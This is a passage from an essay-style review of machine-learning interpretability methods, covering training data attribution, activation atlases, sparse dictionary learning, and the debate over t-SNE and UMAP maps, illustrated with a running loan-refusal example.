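Influence functions imagine a changed dataset. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, keeps the dataset as it was and looks at what happened during training. Neural networks learn in many small steps, each of which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a few examples. In the ideal version, each step uses one example. We record the query's loss before and after every step that used loan $z$, and the total reduction is that loan's influence. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that training on one example at a time would be far too slow in practice. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate the total from checkpoints, copies of the model that engineers save along the way:

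$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_q) \approx \sum_k \eta_k \, \nabla L(z_q, \theta_k)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ are the parameters at checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the step size. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that reduced the loss on $z$ also reduced it on the query. The method needs no Hessian and makes no assumption that training reached a minimum, but it does need the checkpoints.

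TracIn also measures something slightly different, because the order of the data now matters. Suppose a model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it is trained on. If the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and then 10, it ends at about 6.06, and the 10 accounts for 5 of that. If the 10 comes first, it ends at 2.75, of which the 10 accounts for only 0.625. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, use this effect to distinguish between two kinds of data attribution. Some methods estimate what an example contributes on average if one reshuffles the data and retrains, and others estimate what it contributed to one particular model. They complain that researchers often confuse the two. Bob's question is about the classifier that refused him, so a method that keeps the actual training run fixed suits it better. A bank that wants to know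 whether a group of loans will cause trouble in next year's model should prefer the average.

Representer points divide up the output instead. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that, under certain conditions, the score a network gives to a class is an exact sum with one term per training example:

$$\text{score}(x_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, f_i^\top f_q$$

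Here $f_i$ and $f_q$ are the last hidden layer's activations for the training example and the query, so $f_i^\top f_q$ measures how similar the network's representations of the two are. The weight $\alpha_i$ is larger in magnitude for examples where the loss still has a large gradient with respect to the output. Positive terms are called excitatory and negative terms inhibitory. In one case, a network misclassified an antelope as a deer. The strongest inhibitory examples were training images that showed antelopes with other animals but were labeled as the other animal, which had trained the network not to predict "antelope" in such scenes.

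The main condition is that training penalizes large weights in the last layer, with a strength $\lambda$. If we add a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ to the example of the four numbers, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the output drops from 4 to 2, and the shares of 1, 2, 3 and 10 are −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the output is 3.33, and the shares are about −2.92, −1.67, −0.42 and 8.33. Each set of shares adds up exactly to the output of its penalized model, but neither model is the one we started with. For networks already trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues adjust the last layer while keeping its outputs close to the originals. In a check on small photographs, the correlation between the original and adjusted outputs was almost 1.

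Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, nevertheless found that the list for one picture changed with $\lambda$, so it was hard to justify as an explanation of the original model. They also found almost identical lists for all pictures that the network put in the same class, and such a list explains the class more than the output for any one picture. Their own version, which brings back second derivatives and removes the penalty, gave different lists for different pictures. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points are also limited because they use only the last layer's representation, while influence functions use the whole model.

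*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) treats influence functions and representer points as members of one family and TracIn as an extension of it. The methods differ mainly in how they use the model to measure the similarity of two examples.

### Computation and history

The question "why did the classifier refuse Bob?" can be answered in two ways. Feature attribution concerns the computation that led from his application to the refusal, while influential examples concern the history that produced a classifier which computes in that way. Similarly, a doctor might truthfully explain a man's limp by describing how he keeps his weight off his left ankle, or by saying that he broke it last winter.

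It is easy to confuse why a model made a prediction with how training examples affected it. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 22* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, follows the question "Why did the model make this prediction?" with one about which training points were most responsible, and then one about how the prediction would change without a given point. In its example, removing a point lowers a model's confidence that a picture shows a dog from 82% to 79%. This clearly answers the last question, but it answers the first only if causes in the model's training count as explanations.

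According to interventionist accounts of causation, associated above all with James Woodward, influential training examples can explain a model's output. On these accounts, one thing causes another if changing the first, without interfering in some other way, would change the second. To explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed under such changes. The cause can lie in the past or work through an intermediate step. The limping man's fall is over, and his limp now comes from his ankle, but he would be walking normally if he hadn't fallen. The parameters of the bank's model are likewise an intermediate step between the loans and the output. Deleting the loans after training has no effect because the change comes too late, just as repairing the icy pavement would not heal the ankle.

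Koh and Liang carried out interventions of this sort on the dog and fish pictures. The Inception network classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of these, they altered a training picture too slightly for anyone to see, retrained the top layer, and checked whether the network's answer had flipped. Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures was enough for 335 of the 591 (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. By the interventionist standard, training pictures were causes of these outputs. But Koh and Liang designed the alterations to do as much damage as possible, so the result does not imply that deleting an ordinary training picture would have flipped any answers.

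Suppose the classifier puts Bob's risk of default at 31%, and without the most influential loan the figure would have been 30.9%. The loan helps to explain the estimate, but Bob would have been refused without it, because 30.9% is still well above the 23% threshold. To explain the refusal, the bank would probably have to find a group of loans that together pushed the estimate above the threshold. The easy way to do this is to add up the loans' individual scores, but Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) warn in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that if the table contains near-duplicates, the sum counts the same contribution several times.

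The interventionist standard also counts many things as causes, including the step size, the order of the loans and the choice of loss function, as the mean and the median showed. A list of influential loans covers only the causes in the data, and readers need the influence scores to separate the few loans that mattered from the thousands that made a negligible difference. I think the list is still an explanation, though an incomplete one, because an account of the computation also selects among causes.

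The literature supports, to varying degrees, the claim that past training data explain a model's output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, counts explanation by example as a form of interpretability and compares it to doctors citing case studies to justify a treatment. In his example, a model classifies a tumour as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours, which are its nearest neighbours in the space of the model's activations. These neighbours depend on the model, but they need not have affected it, and they could come from patients whose records it never trained on. So Lipton supports showing cases as an explanation, but not the claim that past data explain an output. He also warns that after-the-fact explanations can be plausible but misleading, and asks researchers to state what an explanation should achieve and provide evidence that it does. Claims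 about influence have an advantage here, because retraining the model can refute them.

Biderman and colleagues argue more strongly for studying a model's training history. They accept that asking why a model did something on a particular input is useful, for instance to companies that have to comply with regulations, but call it fundamentally limited as science. They would rather ask why the model developed the behaviour. For example, researchers once hoped that neurons that respond to only one class of pictures would make networks easy to interpret. Later work found that these neurons damaged performance, and a study of training showed that they were left over from its early stages. Someone who looked only at the finished network could easily have taken them for an important part of its computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms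 of models, also includes work that tries to explain the learning process, but notes that most interpretability research still treats the trained model as static.

Still, this only partly supports a list of Bob's influential loans. Biderman and colleagues want explanations that hold for any model a training process might produce, and they are suspicious of details that vary between training runs. A list that changes when the bank shuffles its table is one of those details. It may still be what Bob needs, even if it is of little interest to a scientist.

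Tailor and colleagues state the position most directly, calling training data attribution "a form of explanation that is grounded in data" and contrasting it with attempts to understand a model's internal workings. Their method scores a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about the query without them. This can give different results from influence functions. In a simple Bayesian version of the mean, with no prior opinion about its value, the uncertainty depends on how many numbers there are and not on what they are. Removing any one of the four increases the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.14 nats. The 10 therefore gets the same score as the other numbers, although it is responsible for most of the mean's distance from them. The method seems to explain why the model is as certain as it is rather than why it predicted 4. Researchers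 who agree that data can explain an output may still disagree about which aspect of the output they are explaining.

### Which feature mattered, and how the model used it

A remaining objection is that a list of influential loans doesn't show which columns the classifier relied on. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) raise it too in *Concept Influence*, although they work on training data attribution themselves. They add that the top examples are often only superficially similar to the query.

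Koh and Liang had a partial answer in 2017. Instead of removing a training example, one can ask what would happen if one of its features changed slightly. The same reasoning as before leads to

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert}}(z, z_q)^\top = -\nabla_\theta L(z_q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

which has one number for each column of the training row. A large number means that a small change to that column, in that row, would have noticeably changed the loss on the query.

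Koh and Liang tested this on records of 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, using a simple classifier that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the classifier got many children in the test set wrong. Its coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marks a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for a misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it. The scores for individual columns showed that the child marker contributed a great deal to this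 influence.

In this case the data-side method found both the rows and the column, while the usual practice of reading the coefficients failed. The case was favourable because Koh and Liang had planted the fault, the classifier was simple, and the columns had meanings that a person could understand. Knowing that a single pixel in a photograph was influential would not help anyone, because a pixel has no such meaning.

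Kowal and colleagues address this by using the same formula with a concept in place of the query's loss. They find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the concept, for example with a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from those activations. They then look for the training examples that affect how strongly the query activates that direction. They developed this method for language models, but a bank with a neural network could use it to look for the loans that led the network to treat Bob's employment as unstable. The bank would then have both a feature and the training examples that influenced it, provided that the direction represents unstable employment.

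Proponents of this view also point out that feature attribution is similarly incomplete. A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but often not what the model recognized there. If an incomplete account of the computation still counts as an explanation, it would be inconsistent to reject influential examples merely because they are incomplete.

Even so, none of these additions describes how the model used what it had learned. Koh and Liang could identify a dog picture that helped the Inception network recognize a fish, and they could have confirmed this by retraining the network without the picture. But they would have had to look inside the network to find out why the picture helped.

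## The view that a map explains when it is drawn from the model's activations

To look inside a network, people usually start with its activations. Suppose the bank's classifier is a neural network with a hidden layer of 64 neurons. The bank can run all 50,000 past applications through the network, record the 64 activations for each, and give t-SNE that table instead of the raw columns. The algorithm is the same, but the map now depends on the classifier, because a network with different weights would compute different activations from the same applications. Two borrowers with very different incomes may end up side by side because the network computes nearly the same 64 numbers for both, which the raw table couldn't show.

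People who hold this view care much more about what data is reduced than about which algorithm reduces it. A map of raw photographs groups pictures that have similar colours in similar places, whereas a map of a network's activations on those photographs groups pictures that the network represents alike. Holders of this view needn't claim that a map explains Bob's refusal, because their view is about the network as a whole. In the terms of Nauta and colleagues, it concerns the model's functioning more than its reasoning in one case.

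### From a million pictures to an atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps the activations of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet classes. Andrej Karpathy had already arranged photographs by a network's activations, but viewers of his map saw only the photographs and had to guess which shared features gave neighbouring ones similar activations. Carter and colleagues replaced the photographs with pictures of the activations.

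They started with a million random images from the training set. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of an image, so one layer produces hundreds of activation vectors per image, one for each patch. They kept one random patch from each image, which gave them a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each, and used UMAP to place the vectors on a plane. Since a million dots would be unreadable, they drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell.

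To turn each average into something a person can look at, they used feature visualization. A network normally computes activations from an image. Feature visualization works in the other direction, starting from a target vector $v$ and adjusting an image's pixels step by step until the network's activations $h$ for that image match the target. Carter and colleagues scored the match as

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

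which is the dot product multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $v$. Without the cosine, an image could score well by exciting many neurons strongly, whether or not they belong to the target. If the target is $(1, 0)$, activations of $(4, 4)$ have a dot product of 4 and beat $(3, 0)$, which has 3. With $n = 2$ the scores become 2 and 3, so the activations that point in the right direction win.

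The last step was to label each cell with the class it most supports. For a single activation vector, they estimated the support for class $c$ as

$$h \cdot \nabla_h \text{logit}_c$$

where the logit is the network's raw score for that class. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the score rises with it, and adds up the results. This is feature attribution with neurons in place of pixels. Carter and colleagues averaged it over all the vectors in a cell.

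In the atlas for a middle layer, one region shows animal heads. Fur appears below them, then legs on various kinds of ground, then bare ground that shades into beaches and open water. The water cells support "seashore", but also "starfish" and "sea lion", although they show no animals. Earlier layers mostly contain textures, and the last layer is close to the final classes. For instance, sand and water are separate in the middle layer and both support "sandbar", while a later layer combines them in a single feature. For "fireboat", the strongest cells in one of the middle layers show windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat".

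Carter and colleagues also used what they saw to predict mistakes. When they compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", one icon on the shark side looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two-fifths of the images, and in about half when the experimenters could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that it wasn't merely covering evidence for the original class.

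This is better evidence than an attractive picture, because a person used the display to predict correctly something surprising about the network. However, dimensionality reduction contributed only part of the display. In the comparison plots, an icon's horizontal position was the difference between its support for the two classes, and t-SNE only arranged similar icons vertically. Attribution scores put the baseball on the shark side, and feature visualization made it look like a baseball. The test therefore supports the combination of methods but provides little evidence about whether two neighbouring cells are really alike. Carter and colleagues add that many comparisons reveal no such patches, and that they tested only one network.

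An atlas depends on the images as well as the network. Carter and colleagues sampled the training set to find out what the network had learned to recognize. They suggest that someone could instead run an unfamiliar collection of images through the same network and use the atlas to find out what the collection contains. That would be using a trained model to explore a dataset. A map drawn from activations can explain the model, but whether it does depends on what the user already knows and what she is trying to find out.

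### Taking a network apart

An atlas displays whole activation vectors but doesn't show how the network builds them from simpler parts, which Carter and colleagues list as a limitation. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, uses dimensionality reduction to look for those parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as three steps, in which researchers decompose the network into components, propose what each component does, and test the proposal.

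Single neurons are the obvious components, but many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looked for patterns across neurons. They ran a range of inputs through the network, collected the activations, and applied PCA or a related method, such as non-negative matrix factorization, which only adds parts together. They treated each direction the method returned as a candidate component. Sharkey and colleagues describe the reasoning as a hope that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the computation.

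They also explain why these methods lost ground. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than a layer has neurons, provided that few of the features are active at once. PCA can't return more directions than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features as arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, with exactly one active for each input and all three equally common. The average activation is zero, and the covariance matrix is

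$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} d_j d_j^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the variance is the same in every direction. PCA will return some pair of directions at right angles, but the choice of pair is arbitrary, and no such pair can match more than one of the three features.

Sparse dictionary learning drops the restriction. It approximates each activation vector as

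$$a \approx \sum_{j} c_j\, d_j$$

with many more directions $d_j$ than neurons, but with most of the coefficients $c_j$ equal to zero for any given input. In the commonest version, the sparse autoencoder, a small second network learns both. One layer computes the coefficients from the activations, another rebuilds the activations from them, and training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the use of many coefficients. In the example, a dictionary of three directions could reconstruct every input exactly with one nonzero coefficient each. So while PCA describes the activations with fewer numbers, a sparse dictionary describes them with more, and relies on most of them being zero to keep the result readable.

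Researchers can test this approach in a way they can't test a picture, by replacing a network's activations with the reconstruction, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much worse it performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when this was done to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions, its performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the dictionary was learned from data for the specific task and by 40% when it was learned from the full range of text. A dictionary can therefore look interpretable and still leave out a lot of what the network uses.

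The directions also depend on the data used to find them. Dictionaries from general training text usually lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries from chat-formatted text had one. A list of directions also leaves out how they are arranged relative to each other, which seems to reflect meaning and function. A map might help with that, but it would have to preserve the relations that matter. Maps and dictionaries both describe activations, and the broadest complaint of Sharkey and colleagues is that researchers have paid much less attention to how the weights compute those activations.

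### Grouping cases by what influenced them

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) combined the two kinds of method in this dispute. They wanted to find groups of test examples that a model gets wrong for the same reason, by which they meant that the training data influenced those examples in similar ways.

Bob's bank would get 50,000 influence scores for each case, which is too many to cluster comfortably. Wang and colleagues avoid this by approximating the inverse Hessian in the influence formula with a much smaller number of directions, $H^{-1} \approx M\lambda^{-1}M^\top$, and splitting the result evenly between the two examples:

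$$\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^\top \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The dot product $\mu(z)\cdot\mu(z')$ is then approximately the influence of $z'$ on $z$, apart from the sign convention. In most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, $\mu(z)$ had 100 numbers, even for a network whose gradient had 8.9 million. They prove that cases with similar embeddings must also have similar full lists of influence scores. They then cluster the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

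A simplified case clarifies how this differs from clustering activations. If we consider only the gradients of the last layer and leave out the Hessian, the similarity of two cases is

$$(y - p)^\top (y' - p') \; x^\top x'$$

where $x$ is the last layer's input, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct answer, with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the other. The second factor compares how the network represents the two cases, as an activation map does. The first compares the errors. Take four borrowers whom the network represents identically up to the last layer's input, and suppose for illustration that the errors could still differ as much as we like. If two borrowers repaid although the network gave each a 90% risk of default, the first factor is 1.62. If one of them repaid after a 10% estimate, it is 0.18. If the other borrower defaulted after a 10% estimate, it is −1.62.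 A map of activations alone would put all of them in one spot. The method needs the correct answers to do better, so it could not place Bob.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the method on 1,235 models in which a benchmark's builders had planted a known cause of error. For image classifiers that had seen too few examples of one class, 65% of the ten top-ranked members of a discovered group belonged to the planted group, compared with 40% for Domino, the best earlier method. The method scored higher than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and error type. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, which reduces the last layer's activations to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence. But its false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%, so I consider this result a trade-off rather than clear evidence that influence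 works better than activations.

In one group of ImageNet errors, the network repeatedly misclassified both vine snakes and analog clocks. Wang and colleagues found that the training images most harmful to the group as a whole all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. In another experiment, they added an artificial mark to every training X-ray of one age group. The method found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the most harmful training images carried the mark. The user still has to work out what the harmful images have in common, but the result is about the model in both senses discussed so far, since it depends on the network's representation and its training history.

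### Scrambling the weights and editing the activations

Randomizing a network's weights will generally change a map of its activations. As with the randomization check for saliency maps, it is more useful to check whether the map stops looking meaningful.

It may not. Suppose a layer multiplies an input by a table $W$ with $m$ rows of random weights, each with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. For any two inputs,

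$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - Wx'\|^2 = \|x - x'\|^2$$

With enough rows, the distances between activations will be close to the distances between raw inputs. A map of this untrained layer would therefore look much like a map of the raw data, including any clusters already there. Someone who saw the clusters could easily think the network had learned them.

In the two-column table from earlier, $x_1$ has a variance of 100 but only $x_2$ determines repayment. A neuron with random weights of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, has a variance of $0.36 \times 100 + 0.64 \times 1 = 36.64$, of which 98% comes from the irrelevant column. A neuron that has learned the rule has weights of 0 and 1, so it varies only with $x_2$. If the bank compares the untrained and trained layers, it finds the grouping by repayment only in the trained one. This comparison can show what training added, but a map of the trained network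 alone doesn't include the comparison.

Carter and colleagues report no such comparison, and their atlases aren't well suited to one. They write that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare, and similar features appear in random places even in atlases of two layers of the same network. Comparing the activations before UMAP flattens them would be better, for example by checking how many of each image's nearest neighbours are the same in the trained and the randomized network.

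The other check is to change the displayed structure and see whether the output changes as expected. The baseball patches change the input instead, which alters activations throughout the network, so the result doesn't prove that the effect came through the shared detector. To test that, an experimenter would leave the photograph unchanged, add the baseball cell's average vector to the activations at one position, and check whether the score for "great white shark" rises. In the last layer before the output, we already know the result, because the scores are a linear function of the activations and the atlas's labels come directly from that function. In earlier layers, the labels rely on a linear approximation, so an experiment could contradict them.

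Large, visible structure can fail such a check completely. Let the network's output be $u \cdot a$, where $a$ is a vector of activations, and let $w$ be the first principal component. If we remove that component from the activations, the output changes by

$$-(u \cdot w)(w \cdot a)$$

which is zero whenever $u$ and $w$ are at right angles. The component might account for 99% of the variance in the activations and have no effect on any decision. This is the earlier problem of the map that loses the label, moved inside the network. Networks can carry information from the input that later layers never use, and Sharkey and colleagues raise the same worry about probes, which detect correlations in activations and not necessarily causes of the output.

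t-SNE and UMAP add a further difficulty, since the network never computes the coordinates on the map, and an experimenter has no way to edit them. She has to go back to the activation vectors that a cluster contains and intervene on those. A map of activations therefore describes a representation, and the claim that the representation matters for the output requires evidence from outside the map.

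### Distances, neighbours and an elephant

A map can be wrong even as a description of the activations. If we make an isolated cluster ten times as spread out, t-SNE's adaptive widths grow by the same factor and the probabilities stay the same, so the cluster looks no larger on the map. A large cluster on the map may therefore not be a varied one. The tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* adds that t-SNE may exaggerate differences between groups, and that the number of visible clusters can vary strongly with the perplexity. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, which introduces software for displaying such errors, also mentions that maps can show paths between groups that do not exist in the data. Carter and colleagues trace paths across their atlas, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but caution that they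 don't know how these paths run in the original space.

The sharpest argument about this took place in biology. Researchers in single-cell genomics measure the activity of thousands of genes in thousands of cells, and routinely publish t-SNE or UMAP maps of the data. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the sets share about 14 of their 30 members. The paper also ranked cell types by how close they were to each other, and the rankings on the map and in the full data had a correlation of at most 0.4.

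Chari and Pachter also found over two million small groups in which the cells were all about equally far from one another. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but the map scattered both kinds of group in the same way. Some of this distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart. The paper cites a result that preserving the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

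One of their examples shows how comparing models by eye can mislead. They merged two sets of pancreas cells twice, using a different method each time. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar extent in the full data, but on the UMAP maps one appeared to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. *scArchon*, a benchmark for models that predict how cells respond to a treatment, notes that the original publications used different reduction techniques to illustrate how well predicted cells matched real ones, and that some techniques visually suggest more overlap than others.

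Chari and Pachter concluded that the maps are counterproductive even for exploration. To make the point, they built Picasso, a neural network that forces data into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. On their two measures, which concern the distances between classes and the spread within them, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better than them.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result and rejected the conclusion. Both measures reward the preservation of distances, which t-SNE and UMAP were never meant to achieve. They added four measures of whether a map keeps neighbourhoods and classes together:

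| What the measure compares | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA in two dimensions and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| How often the 10 nearest points on the map have the same cell type | over 90% | under 62% |
| How many of the 10 nearest in the full data are still among the 10 nearest on the map | 15% to 40% | under 5% |
| How compact and separate the cell types are (silhouette coefficient) | higher by more than 0.3 | |
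| How well clusters on the map match the cell types (adjusted mutual information) | higher by more than 0.25 | |

The original cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured methods that produce clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the analysis on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusions.

The two teams agree on more of the facts than their titles suggest. Both find that a map loses most of a cell's exact neighbours, and both advise against calculating anything from map coordinates. Lause and colleagues consider it enough that the new neighbours are usually of the same type as the old ones. The results appear to conflict on one point, which is how well a cell's neighbours on the map predict its label. Chari and Pachter found them consistently worse than neighbours in higher-dimensional versions of the data, whereas Lause and colleagues found them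 about as good or better. The teams used different numbers of neighbours and partly different datasets, which may explain the difference.

The elephant argument seems to fail, because an arbitrary shape doesn't keep cell types apart. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on the map than in the full data. They take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide and not worth preserving. But it could also mean that the map makes the types look more distinct than they are. Which interpretation is right presumably depends on the data, and the map can't show which. Lause and colleagues themselves want researchers to use maps to form hypotheses and then check them in the full data.

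These measurements come from gene activity, so the exact figures may not carry over to neural network activations, but the kinds of error should, since the algorithms are the same. An atlas also averages whatever vectors UMAP put in one cell of the grid, so if those vectors are not alike, the icon depicts an average that the network may never produce. Carter and colleagues considered clustering the original vectors instead, which keeps each average close to vectors the network does produce. They decided against it mainly because the icons were subjectively worse and less interpretable. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, they gave up some assurance of faithfulness for plausibility.

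### Explaining the map itself

If a map can mislead, its reader may want to know why a point is where it is. Two groups treat the dimensionality reduction as a model in its own right and apply methods to it that others use on classifiers.

Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, use counterfactuals. The user picks a point $x$ and a place $y^*$ on the map where it might have been, and an algorithm looks for a small change that would move it there. If $\phi$ is the function that places points on the map, the algorithm minimizes

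$$\|x - x'\|_1 + C\,\|\phi(x') - y^*\|_2$$

or a close variant of it. The first term favours changes to few columns, and $C$ sets how much it matters to hit the target exactly. Suppose a PCA axis gives one column a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.8, and the user asks why Bob is at 2 on that axis and not at 5. Raising the second column by 3.75 would move him there, and so would raising the first by 5. Neither answer is the only right one, so Artelt and colleagues compute several, forbidding each new answer to change the columns that earlier ones used.

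In their main illustration, Artelt and colleagues simulated a fault in one of 29 pressure sensors in a water network, which made some measurements appear as outliers on the map. They asked what changes would move an outlier to the position of each normal point, and the faulty sensor needed the largest total change. The method did less well in some systematic tests, where they altered three columns and counted how many the explanations recovered. After a constant shift in a breast cancer dataset, it recovered 42% of the altered columns with PCA and 13% with an autoencoder. A simple comparison method recovered all of them, but only by changing about two thirds of the columns each time. Artelt and colleagues also note that a suggested change may be unrealistic and that they had not yet tested the explanations on people. Their algorithms need an explicit function $\phi$, which basic t-SNE lacks.

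Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, get around this by using only the original points and their final positions. For each point they take its nearest neighbours in the original data and fit a table of numbers $J$, so that a small step $h$ in the data corresponds to a step of about $Jh$ on the map. They then split $J$ into its two main directions of movement, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with strengths $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2$, and score column $j$ as

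$$\phi_j = |v_{1j}x_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}|v_{2j}x_j|$$

This is feature attribution for a position on a map. $\lambda_1$ also measures distortion, since the map stretches the point's surroundings if $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and shrinks them if it is below 1. Across seven datasets, $\lambda_1$ correlated at between 0.37 and 0.92 with a direct comparison of distances before and after the reduction.

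The main weakness is the assumption that the map is locally smooth. For data with more than 50 columns, Meneses and colleagues also run PCA on each neighbourhood first, so the explanation of one reduction depends on a second and gets worse if PCA discards important information.

In their last case study, they trained the VGG16 network further on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, recorded 512 activations per photograph from its last convolutional layer, and mapped the photographs with t-SNE. Most cats were on one side and most dogs on the other, and the scores highlighted the animals' faces. One cat was among the dogs, apparently because of its legs. A few small clusters contained both cats and dogs, and the scores for those highlighted the wire fences and grids that filled much of each picture.

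Meneses and colleagues suggest that the features behind the map appear to match the ones the classifier uses, but add that this needs further investigation. The fence clusters are a reason for doubt. They show that the network represents fences, but a feature that puts cats and dogs in the same cluster can't be what the network uses to tell them apart.

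## The view that understanding the dataset is part of interpretability

The fence clusters are still a finding about the photographs. Anyone planning to train on the collection would want to know that many of the animals are behind wire, whether or not a particular network uses the fences. People who count such findings as interpretability usually give one of two reasons. One is that researchers often train a model to study something else, such as a disease or a market, so the model is only a means of getting knowledge from data. The other is that a model's data shaped its behaviour, so studying the data is a way of studying the model.

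### One definition in two versions

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines the field as using machine-learning models to extract relevant knowledge "about domain relationships contained in data". Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen. By this definition, the model is a tool for studying its domain, which in our example is lending. If Bob's bank learns from its classifier that large loans to people with short credit histories tend to default, that finding counts as an interpretation, even though it may not be why the classifier refused Bob.

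This wording arguably excludes the discovery of a model's mistakes. Suppose again that the classifier learned to refuse retired people because of a clerical error. Retired people don't really default more often, so this is hardly a domain relationship. The journal version, *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (October 2019), revised the definition so that the knowledge comes "from a machine-learning model" and concerns relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". This covers both real patterns among borrowers and the classifier's mistake.

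In both versions, Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how faithfully an interpretation describes what the model learned. Explaining Bob's refusal requires only descriptive accuracy, but using a model to learn about borrowers requires both, because an error in either the model or its interpretation can make the conclusion wrong.

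They also ask for stability, and warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes under small, reasonable changes to the data or the model. This at least partly conflicts with the demand for model dependence. If the aim is to understand the data, a result that changes between equally good models is suspect, because the data haven't changed.

### Taxonomies with a branch for data

Several taxonomies include understanding the data. Schwalbe and Finzel's includes pre-model interpretability, which means understanding the data before building a model. Zhou and Hu have a category called "explaining data", but they say that explaining the data does not necessarily explain the model. The taxonomy of IBM's toolkit also separates explaining data from explaining models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, includes dimension reduction for visualization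 among its ten challenges for the field. This is a little surprising, because the survey introduces the ten as challenges in designing inherently interpretable models, and a visualization of raw data is not a predictive model.

These taxonomies are evidence of how researchers use the word "interpretability", but they do little to settle the dispute, because the ones that include data mostly treat it separately from the model. One could accept all of them and still apply Nauta and colleagues' exclusion rule.

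### Explaining the difference between two datasets

*What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) treats explaining data as a task of its own. The intended user has two datasets from the same domain, such as real and synthetic medical records, and wants to know how they differ. Standard tests can detect a difference between datasets or measure its size, but Babbar and colleagues want an explanation that a person can act on. As far as they can tell, feature attributions and counterfactuals can't provide one, because those methods explain a model. Their framework combines maps, representative examples, descriptions of text and, for labeled tables, influential examples.

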